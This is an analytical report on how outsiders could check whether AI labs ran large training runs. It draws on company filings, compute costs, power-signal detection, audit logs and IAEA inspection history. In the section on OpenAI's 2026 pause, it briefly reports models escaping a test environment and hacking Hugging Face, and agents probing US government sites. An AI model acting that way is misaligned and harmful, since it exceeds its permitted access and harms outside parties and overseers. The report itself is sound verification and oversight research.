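A lab's silence about its current training is almost no evidence that a large run is under way, because leading AI labs rarely publish anything about training in progress. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 already omitted the model's size, hardware, training computation and data. If a lab would publish nothing about its current training in 95% of the months with a large run and 90% of the months without one, silence is only 1.06 times as likely with a run as without one. An analyst also cannot treat the lack of a paper as evidence that no run took place, because a lab normally publishes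 its paper when it releases the model, months after training, and may publish nothing about a model it keeps for itself.

The method could still work on developers that normally publish. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gave the number of chip-hours used in training, and a sudden end to such reports would deserve attention. But the company might have stopped only to protect its methods from competitors.

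### What a company's accounts contain

It is harder for a developer to avoid spending money on a training run than to avoid publicizing it. A run on rented chips appears in the developer's accounts as a cloud bill. A company that buys chips reports the purchase as capital spending, usually a quarter or more before the chips are running, and then spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Purchase commitments and leases show capacity that a company expects to have later. Research costs combine salaries, experiments and training.

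None of these entries is a record of a run. If a company already owns the chips, the extra cost of a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP is mostly electricity. At 12 to 31 megawatts and an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs $2 million to $6 million. Spending on rented chips can be just as uninformative, because a customer with a multi-year contract pays the same whether it uses the chips for training, for answering users' questions or not at all.

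Anthropic's accounts became public only when it prepared to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), followed on 26 October. Anyone investigating a training run from January therefore had to wait almost ten months for the company's own figures.

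Anthropic's filings show compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months, partly because computing bought at short notice costs much more than long-term capacity. The company had also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

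Commitments on that scale reveal a lot about capacity in the coming years, but they don't show which jobs it will run. Not all the chips appear among the developer's own assets, either. In *Anthropic's S-1*, Smalera (2026) mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion kept off the company's balance sheet. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which outside investors lend the money for Anthropic's buildout, while Broadcom and Google make Anthropic's future payments more dependable.

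The split of compute spending between research and serving customers slightly narrows the range of how much could have gone to training. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that $4.1 billion went to training and $2.7 billion to inference in 2025. In the first half of 2026, most compute spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

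"Research" still covers far more than finished models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models that companies released. For OpenAI in 2024, these final runs took about $500 million out of $5 billion, or 9.6%. The shares were 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest, which was most of the budget in all three cases, went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, including models never released. An undisclosed run would be part of this remainder.

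### The price of a run

Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a run by multiplying the chip-hours it needs by a chip's hourly rental price. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 35 million H100e-hours at 40% utilization. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the run costs $104 million.

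The hourly price of renting an H100 depends on the week and on who measures it. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an advertised rate of $3.53, while customers paid $2.74. 정's Korean-language report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), gave an early September rate of $3.28, up 22% in a month. At these rates, the run would cost between $96 million and $124 million.

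Utilization matters more. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and mostly use the slower 16-bit speed. On those assumptions, the same run would cost $237 million to $552 million at $2.95 an hour. But an analyst testing a denial should again assume the cheapest plausible run. Large customers get discounts, and Anthropic also uses Google and Amazon chips that cost less. For 2024, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the low end of Anthropic's effective price at $1.50 per H100e-hour. The table combines that price with 60% utilization and compares the result with the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

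| Size of run (FLOP) | Cost at 40% and $2.95 | Share of the quarter's compute spending | Cost at 60% and $1.50 | Share of the quarter's compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $104 million | 1% | $35 million | 0.4% |
| 10^27 | $1.04 billion | 10% | $351 million | 3.5% |
| 10^28 | $10.4 billion | 104% | $3.5 billion | 35% |

Nobody could tell from these accounts that a 10^26 FLOP run had not taken place. Such a run costs $104 million, so skipping it would have lowered quarterly operating expenses from $17.5 billion to $17.4 billion. Expenses had just risen by $6.9 billion in one quarter, enough to pay for 66 such runs. A single rise in rental prices could also offset the saving. If 5% of the quarter's compute bill followed the market price, a 22% rise would add about $90 million to $110 million, depending on whether that 5% is measured before or after the rise.

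A training run of 10^27 FLOP costs enough to matter to the company, but to tell from its accounts that the run did not happen, outsiders would need to know how much it would have spent otherwise. Anthropic's promise to postpone pretraining its next frontier model is an example. The chips reserved for that run cost the same during the delay, and the company can use them for experiments or customers, so its fourth-quarter accounts could look the same whether or not it kept the promise.

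Only a run near 10^28 FLOP would strain the quarterly budget. Even then, the low cost estimate leaves almost two-thirds of the money for other work, so a reader of the accounts could judge such a run unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Where spending does set a limit

Accounts are much better evidence about small companies. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing from October 2024 to September 2025. Denain and Wu took this figure from the documents for its Hong Kong share sale. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost at least $351 million on the table's low-cost assumptions, two and a half times that amount. An analyst can rule out such a run for that year with some confidence, provided that nobody else supplied the computing and that MiniMax did not record part of the cost elsewhere.

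A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost MiniMax at least $35 million, a quarter of its spending on research computing. That is more than the estimated 22.6%, or about $32 million, that it spent on all its released models combined. A secret run of that size is therefore improbable, but MiniMax could have afforded one.

Z.ai spent more, $216 million over a similar period, and the same calculation would rule out a 10^27 FLOP run with that money. But that figure is incomplete, because Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment and its prospectus does not separately report what it spent on its own hardware for research. Denain and Wu think Z.ai relies mainly on outside computing services, so the gap is probably small, but an analyst would have to estimate it before relying on the limit. MiniMax's figure has no such gap because the company uses only cloud services for research.

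Both limits assume that the company paid a market price. If a shareholder or local government lent it chips for free, the cost would not appear in its accounts.

Estimating chip counts from spending also introduces errors. Epoch AI's spending-based estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2024 was 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the 384,000 it calculated from the company's disclosed power capacity. In 2025, Anthropic's reported cloud spending was 42% of OpenAI's, but its data center capacity was about 75% of OpenAI's, according to a leaked memo. One explanation is that Anthropic's spending rose late in the year. The S-1 supports this. It lists compute expenses of $2.3 billion for the first half, which would leave about $4.5 billion of the year's reported $6.8 billion for the second half, if both figures cover the same costs.

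### Leaks and other companies' filings

The leaked memo came from OpenAI, which had estimated Anthropic's capacity for OpenAI's investors. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allowed a larger margin of error for this estimate than for OpenAI's figures about itself. Most published estimates of private labs' spending depend on similar leaks, and a few can now be checked against Anthropic's filings.

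In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated reports that Anthropic would spend about $3 billion on computing in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. The filed total for the two quarters was $8.945 billion, within 1% of the leaks, though some of that accuracy is luck because the leaked figures were so round. Five days before the third-quarter results, Mowshowitz repeated Bloomberg's figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. According to Nolan, the filing gave $17 billion and 15%. The four-point difference in margin amounts to $680 million, which would pay for more than six runs of 10^26 FLOP. Reporters can evidently get a private company's totals almost right, but the remaining error is too large for those totals to reveal a single run.

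Business partners sometimes disclose what a private company does not. Smalera points out that SpaceX's filing revealed Anthropic's reported contract to rent computing from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, while Anthropic's own filing was sealed. The contract was a strong sign of new capacity, but the amount of capacity was harder to judge. At $2.95 an hour per H100 equivalent, the payment would rent about 580,000 of them, almost twice the 300,000 in Colossus 1. The deal also covered part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid well above the usual price.

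Loan records can also help trace chips. According to EconoTimes, documents filed in China connect a rack of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, used as collateral for a $14 million loan, to a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing chips. The rack holds 72 chips, or roughly 180 H100e, and would need 22 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The loan is therefore a lead on where restricted chips went, but not evidence of a frontier run.

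An insider's account could be much more direct than any of these documents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, because they can test many kinds of claims and have strong precedents. One precedent, the SEC's program, pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three informants shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

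The lack of a leak is stronger evidence against a run if more people would have known about it and each was more likely to talk. If 200 people know of a forbidden run, and each independently has a 0.2% chance of telling a reporter within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998^200, or 33%. At 1% each, it is 87%. Nobody knows the true probability for each person, and colleagues who share the same loyalties or fears do not decide independently. The calculation also applies only to runs that insiders think are wrong, because employees have little reason to call a reporter about a run that breaks no promise they know of.

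### Procurement notices and state programs

A state program may not have to publish accounts, but parts of it may buy equipment through public tenders. Tender notices can appear before delivery and sometimes name the supplier, product and price. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy searched about 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and identified 343 contracts for AI equipment. They could describe what the military was buying AI for, but they had only unclassified records.

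*Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a later study of the same kind of records, identified 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Even 97 H100s would need about 41 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The military surely had more chips than the notices showed, so the small number reflects the limits of the records more than the military's capacity. Procurement notices can reveal a program that a state has not tried to hide. Finding no such notices is only weak evidence that no secret program exists, because the state decides which contracts to classify.

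### What the law makes companies disclose

A company's silence is stronger evidence when the law requires it to disclose. A company that sells shares in the United States can be liable for false or misleading statements in its registration documents and must publish quarterly results after registering, so outsiders have good reason to trust its totals. But securities law has no specific reporting category for training runs, and a run costing 0.6% of a quarter's expenses is unlikely to need separate mention.

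| Actor | Public financial evidence | Usual delay | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed US company, such as Google | Quarterly accounts that do not separate the AI lab's computing | Up to 40 days after the quarter | Very little, because total spending is so large |
| Private US lab | Leaks and partners' filings, until it prepares to sell shares | Irregular; almost ten months for Anthropic's January 2026 costs | Very little at 10^26 FLOP |
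| Chinese company listing in Hong Kong | Research computing costs, in the cases of MiniMax and Z.ai | About three to six months | A run of 10^27 FLOP by MiniMax in the year covered |
| Unlisted Chinese company | Loan records, leaks and suppliers' filings | Irregular | Very little |
| State program | Unclassified procurement notices | Irregular | Almost nothing |

AI laws are more directly relevant to the question. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, so a model kept inside the company needs no report. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission must keep a public list of these models, though it can withhold trade secrets. If a company subject to this duty is missing from the list, it has stayed below the threshold,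 broken the law or trained a model that the Commission has not yet listed. A developer that does not offer its models in the EU can legally stay off the list.

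## Telling whether a known data center was used for training

Sometimes an analyst knows where a data center is, which chips it holds and how much power it draws, but the owner says the chips were used for something other than training. DeepSeek may soon be an example. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode. DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them.

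If these chips match the average for Huawei's 2026 output, they have the computing power of about 94,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16 days. DeepSeek's earlier failure to train on Huawei chips makes such a run less likely, but Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well as inference. Outsiders would have to notice a switch to training that lasted only two or three weeks. Even chips that only do inference can contribute to training by generating the attempts for a reinforcement learning run that DeepSeek carries out elsewhere.

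### Roofs, heat and monthly power totals

The same servers can train a model one week and answer users' questions the next, and the same rooftop cooling units run in both cases. A thermal image therefore shows that the chips are in use, but not whether they are training a model.

Cluster size used to be a better hint. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) assumed that inference was intermittent and ran on separate, low-power equipment. If that were still true, a very large cluster would probably be for training. DeepSeek's plan doesn't fit the assumption, since the chips are part of a project that aims for about a gigawatt.

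A monthly electricity total could help a little. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), training uses about 90% of the chips' peak power on average and inference about 50%, though the inference figure was assumed, not measured. On those numbers, two weeks of training in a four-week month would raise the average from 50% to 70%, a factor of 1.4, which is no larger than the usual error in an outside estimate of a site's IT power. An analyst who also had the previous month's total could see the increase, but new customers or newly installed chips would also explain it.

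The daily pattern of load is a weak clue too. Customers usually ask fewer questions at night, so a load that falls then suggests inference. But the owner can fill those hours with less urgent work, including training.

### Chips working in step

The most promising signal of training is a rapid rise and fall in power demand. In each step of pretraining, all the chips compute, then exchange results before any of them can start the next step. They use more power while computing than while communicating, and because they switch together, the whole building's demand can rise and fall about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the chips start new ones as others finish.

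*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) puts these swings at tens of megawatts, with one cycle every 1 to 20 seconds. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, power drops by about 30% during each exchange. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 124 megawatts, and a 30% drop from that minimum would be about 37 megawatts.

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter on a data center's power supply could reveal this cycle. They simulated five-minute recordings from a facility where one large job used 90% of the power and a few small training jobs used the rest. The large job was training in some recordings and inference in others.

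The length of a training step changes over time, for example when one chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. A test for a single fixed frequency therefore works badly. It detected 98% of perfectly regular runs but only 23% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues' program instead cuts each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for the path through the pieces with the highest score:

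score = (sum of contrasts along the path − sum of frequency shifts) / number of pieces

The contrast is the logarithm of how much stronger a frequency is than the typical one in its piece. Each shift of 0.0625 cycles a second between pieces lowers the score by one point. A training run scores high because its frequency stays strong and moves slowly, while inference produces only scattered peaks. The program reports training when the score exceeds about 0.91. It detected at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the inference recordings.

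A day has 288 five-minute periods, so that rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that never trained anything. Kimpson and colleagues also evaluated whole days of observation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even at this lower rate, monitoring all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database every day from March to June would produce about 12 false alarms.

The simulations are encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real data center. The program also only detects the cycle, and an Nvidia A100 chip's power management can produce a similar one without any training. Kimpson and colleagues simulate that cycle at 0.38 repetitions a second.

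### Who could measure the swings

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. A one-second average covers about one whole cycle, so the high and low parts cancel out. A typical utility meter records a value every 15 to 60 minutes, so each value averages over hundreds or thousands of cycles.

Measurements closer to the chip are more informative but need more access. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not used to fit it.

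| Measurement | Time resolution | Does it show the cycle? | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal satellite image | A single moment | No | Anyone who buys it |
| Ordinary utility meter | Usually 15 to 60 minutes | No | The utility and its customer |
| Grid recorder | 30 or 60 readings a second | Yes, if the swings are large enough | Grid companies |
| Inspectors' meter at the site | At least 2 readings a second | Yes, in simulations | Inspectors with access |
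| Probe on one chip | 10 million readings a second | Yes, in the laboratory | Anyone who can reach the chip |

Grid companies already own suitable recorders, and at least one has recorded a cycle of this kind. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of 160 documents on how data centers affect the grid, describes a year-long record from Dominion, a Virginia utility, in which power swings appeared after an outage. The swings repeated about every 2.5 seconds and came from a data center's normal work, though engineers first thought the grid was unstable. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* also mentions monitoring reports that link AI data centers to swings about once a second.

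Dominion's record shows that a recorder outside a data center can detect the rhythm of the computing inside, but it is weaker evidence that such a recorder can identify training. The 2.5-second cycle is slightly too slow for the large runs that Kimpson and colleagues simulate. It fits their smaller fine-tuning jobs, but a chip's power management can produce a similar cycle. In another case, Dominion traced an oscillation of almost 15 cycles a second to an area with many data centers, and the owner confirmed that backup power equipment had caused it.

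The recordings generally stay with the companies that made them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite a simulation study in which the researchers acknowledged that they could not confirm real power signatures without proprietary data. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* also notes the absence of real-world data. Outsiders mostly hear about large disturbances, such as the one on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of data center demand moved to backup power after a fault on a transmission line in Virginia. Reports of such events give the amount of demand that disappeared, but they wouldn't help anyone confirm that a company had stopped training, because a reduction in computing can look the same from the grid as a switch to backup power.

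### Smoothing and mixed work

The cycle may become harder to detect even where nobody wants to hide it. Large swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so data center operators have good reason to remove them. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits each data center's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. The 37-megawatt swing above would probably exceed that limit.

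Engineers have several ways to comply. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a power supply for server racks that turns a sudden 80% drop in power draw into a gradual change over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a trial of software that smooths the chips' power use. With such smoothing, a grid recorder might show a steady load throughout a large pretraining run. A steady load is therefore good evidence against training only if the analyst knows the site has no smoothing.

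Mixed workloads also weaken the signal. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* explains that power swings add up when one pretraining job uses most of a cluster. When many jobs run with different timing, their swings partly cancel. A hundred equal jobs with independent timing would typically produce only a tenth of the swing of one job on the same chips. This is a serious problem at the largest sites, where a run of 10^26 FLOP can use a small fraction of the chips. Deliberate concealment would weaken the evidence further, though Kimpson and colleagues found that it could make training much more expensive.

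### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, provides a real claim to test. The company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also said its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

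OpenAI paused training for two reasons. In July, its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model it was developing, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Other research and work on products for customers continued.

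The statement is too vague to check. It identifies the company and the kind of training, but does not cover pretraining, older models or any model not intended for deployment. It does not specify the amount of computation, the sites or which two weeks it covers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a pause in Astra's development on 7 August, while a later Associated Press story dated the company's first halt to July.

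Suppose OpenAI had published the dates and sites of the training pause. It used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If a tenth of them had been working on the paused training, a two-week pause would have cut the compute spent on it by about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If those 170,000 H100e had sat idle, power demand would have fallen by roughly 145 to 215 megawatts, which someone with good power data might have noticed. But OpenAI could have reassigned the chips to customers or other research, in which case total power demand would hardly have changed.

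The one-second cycle would not have helped much either. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate reinforcement learning, which is partly inference, so their detection rates don't apply to it.

No outsider appears to have published a check of the pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay Astra's release. So the company gave the government a similar account, but it could have delayed the release and kept training. The best reason to believe OpenAI is that many of its employees would have known if the statement was false. OpenAI also admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a company would not normally want to advertise, although by then it had something to gain from looking cautious.

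In late September OpenAI announced another pause, this time in training its latest models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Because this depended on the company's own confidence, outsiders again could not know how long the pause was supposed to last.

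### Training across several data centers

An analyst who checks one large site at a time could also miss a run that is spread across several. In such a run, each site keeps a copy of the model, trains it on different text and regularly exchanges updates with the others. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data center in 2023.

Exchanging updates between sites is the difficult part. For a model with a trillion weights, stored as two bytes each, one full set of updates is two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes one second, exchanging updates after every step would leave the chips idle almost all the time. Exchanging them only once every 500 steps would cut the idle time to about a quarter of the total, or less if the chips keep computing during the transfer. But the copies of the model may drift apart between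 exchanges, so that the model learns less from the same computation.

Public training runs over the internet have been small. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with ten billion weights, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips did 83% as much work as they would have without exchanging data between sites, or 96% when all the sites were in the United States. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is among the largest such runs. Its 72 billion weights and roughly 1.1 trillion word fragments of training data imply about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a two-hundredth of the threshold in California's law. These runs are a poor guide to what a leading AI lab could do, because a company with fast private connections between its own data centers can do far more than volunteers on the internet.

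Splitting the 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP across sites at 83% efficiency would raise the number of chips needed from 146,000 to about 176,000 H100e. This makes a limit based on the developer's total number of chips slightly more useful, but splitting the run also makes the search for buildings harder. Ten equal sites would each need about 17,600 H100e and 15 to 37 megawatts. If a search had an independent 8% chance of finding each site, it would have a 57% chance of finding at least one. But the analyst might wrongly rule that site out because it could not have completed the run alone in 100 days. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to add up the capacity of all the sites that one developer could have used, including rented ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise says that inspectors would have to rule out large, decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data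 centers.

Chips within each site still work in step, so each site's power use has its own cycle, but the swing is about a tenth as large as it would be if the run used a single site.

### What released models reveal

A new model proves that its developer trained something before the release date. Testing the model on recent events can narrow the dates. If it can describe events in May without searching the web, some of its training must have taken place after them. This could expose a false claim that all training had stopped in March. But a small update would be enough to add information about May, so the test reveals little about the size of the run.

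Outsiders learn even less if a developer releases nothing. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's unreleased model Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The public knew of Astra's abilities because OpenAI had decided to disclose them in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anyone who had judged the company's training only by its released models would have missed Astra.

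Public tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later, which left even a much stronger model little room to improve. METR had a similar difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview, which could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Flat scores over six months are therefore compatible with a pause in training, a test that has become too easy, or a better model that the developer has not released.

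Anthropic also argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. Checking most claims about what a known data center was doing requires inside evidence too.

### What company records would add

Anthropic's published computing allocation is a start, but its total for research would stay the same if the company stopped one run and gave the chips to another research project. To check a claim about a particular run, somebody has to see the individual jobs.

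Dean and Larsen propose logs in which a company would record each research job's owner, chip type, time, code and data, with links to any other jobs that job started. An auditor could use these links to add up all the computation that went into one set of weights, which is needed to support a claim about a training run's total FLOP.

The public would see much less. About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of its computing that went to each broad purpose. Experiments, data generation and training would all count as research on capabilities, so these figures could confirm a general slowdown but not that a particular training run didn't take place. Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish the figures in a form that makes false reporting punishable, such as its financial disclosures.

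The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the work it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a forbidden run used 10% of the computing for that work, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including it. At 1%, the chance falls to 26%, though it rises to 88% over seven reports. The sample would reveal the run only if the company described it honestly, which is one reason the proposal includes an outside auditor.

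Dean and Larsen's estimated error of about 6% is small for measuring how a company divides its computing, but large for a claim about one run. If it means 6% of all computing, it would equal about 102,000 H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025. In 100 days, those chips could perform 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, or slightly more than 10^27 at 60%, so an audit with that error could not rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP by arithmetic alone. However, one hidden job is unlikely to account for the whole error, and an auditor with the logs should find a job on 100,000 chips more easily than many small mistakes.

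Independent measurements could reveal jobs missing from the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors repeat a sample of the declared jobs on trusted computers, and check whether the declared work adds up to the total computing they estimate from power meters and other sensors. If a run were missing from the log, the declared work would fall short of that total. Parts of this method still need to be developed and tested, whereas interviews and whistleblower programs could begin with little preparation.

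Outside evaluators already see some internal evidence, but they have used it to answer other questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared for one earlier review. The material included an internal review of the company's own report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and details of a staff survey. METR also considered five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report.

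An evaluator with similar access could ask Anthropic for a particular data center's records from a given month and say whether they showed a training run. Anthropic would probably want to redact those records, as it did with most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment, so the public would have to decide how far to trust the evaluator.

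## What arms control learned about proving that something did not happen

For half a century, arms inspectors have judged claims that something did not happen, often with much better access than the public has to an AI company. In several cases the truth came out later, so we can see what misled them. Much of this experience comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them.

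### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad twice a year, but the facilities they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The inspectors found no sign that Iraq had diverted declared material.

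They were right about that material. But Iraq also had a secret weapons program, partly in buildings next to the ones under inspection (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*).

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. On their first visit, in May 1991, the inspectors still found no positive evidence of a secret program. But they noticed that a site called Tarmiya had needed a huge supply of electricity, which did not fit Iraq's statement that it made transformers there. Governments then passed on better intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed that as soon as the inspectors had left, Iraqis dug up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha. The objects were magnets for enriching uranium by a method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier.

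During the second inspection, guards refused to let the team into a military camp, so two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues caught up with it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. According to the IAEA, the team then concluded that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment program. In July Iraq admitted working on three methods of enrichment and declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium. A former inspector's assessment on exportcontrols.info puts the expected start of large-scale production in the mid-1990s.

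The Federation of American Scientists says Iraq continued to understate what the program had achieved. Much of the missing detail emerged only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in August 1995.

Before 1991 the inspectors correctly answered a narrower question than the one that mattered. The same could happen with AI if evaluators checked every job in a company's main data center and outsiders took the result as a finding about the whole company.

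### What the IAEA means by "no indication"

The failure in Iraq led to a review that took more than five years. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, it was now clear that the IAEA had to be able to detect undeclared material and activities as well as the diversion of declared material. In 1997 its board approved a model for an additional protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. The state must then provide information about its whole nuclear industry, including research plans and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, and can ask to visit other places in the country to resolve an inconsistency. They can also wipe surfaces there for traces of nuclear material.

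The protocol allows the IAEA to draw what it calls the broader conclusion. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), this conclusion rests on three findings about a state: no indication that it diverted declared material, no indication of undeclared production at declared sites, and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". On this basis the IAEA concluded, for that year only, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

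To reach it, the IAEA compares the state's declarations with its own measurements and with other information, including open sources, and looks for inconsistencies. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* adds that it must have carried out enough inspection work and dealt with any anomalies. In 2024 it performed more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, and the IAEA reported these results:

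| Type of agreement | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Full agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still under way | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Full agreement without additional protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
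| Agreement covering particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Those items remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Voluntary agreement of a nuclear-weapon state | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed | 5 |
| Outdated agreement for states with little nuclear material | None | 15 |

The IAEA also looks for signs of undeclared activity in the 31 states without a protocol. If it finds none, it still does not draw the broader conclusion, because without a protocol it cannot give "credible assurance" that there was no undeclared activity. Finding no signs therefore supports a strong conclusion about Japan, which has a protocol in force, but a much weaker conclusion about a country without a protocol.

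"No indication" is an accurate report of what the inspectors found, but the IAEA infers from it that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" only when its access was good enough. An analyst who finds no sign of a training run can always report that, but needs access equivalent to what the protocol gives inspectors to conclude that no run took place.

Sometimes the IAEA declines to draw even the weaker conclusion. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place (IAEA, 2026). The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that for 2025 the agency drew no conclusion about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The inspectors did not know whether Iran had diverted the material, and they did not accuse it of doing so.

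It is hard to measure how often the broader conclusion is wrong. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure of the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty, while weaker predecessors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. But each strong system had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If a system caught three out of three attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, by the same formula that applies to Clymer's satellite test. The known attempts also leave out any violation that nobody has discovered.

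### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Twelve years after the Gulf War, governments made the opposite error about Iraq. Inspectors had left the country in December 1998. For the next four years, the IAEA could only check once a year on the nuclear material still under its seals, according to a report published online by the Acronym Institute. In December 2002, Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons left.

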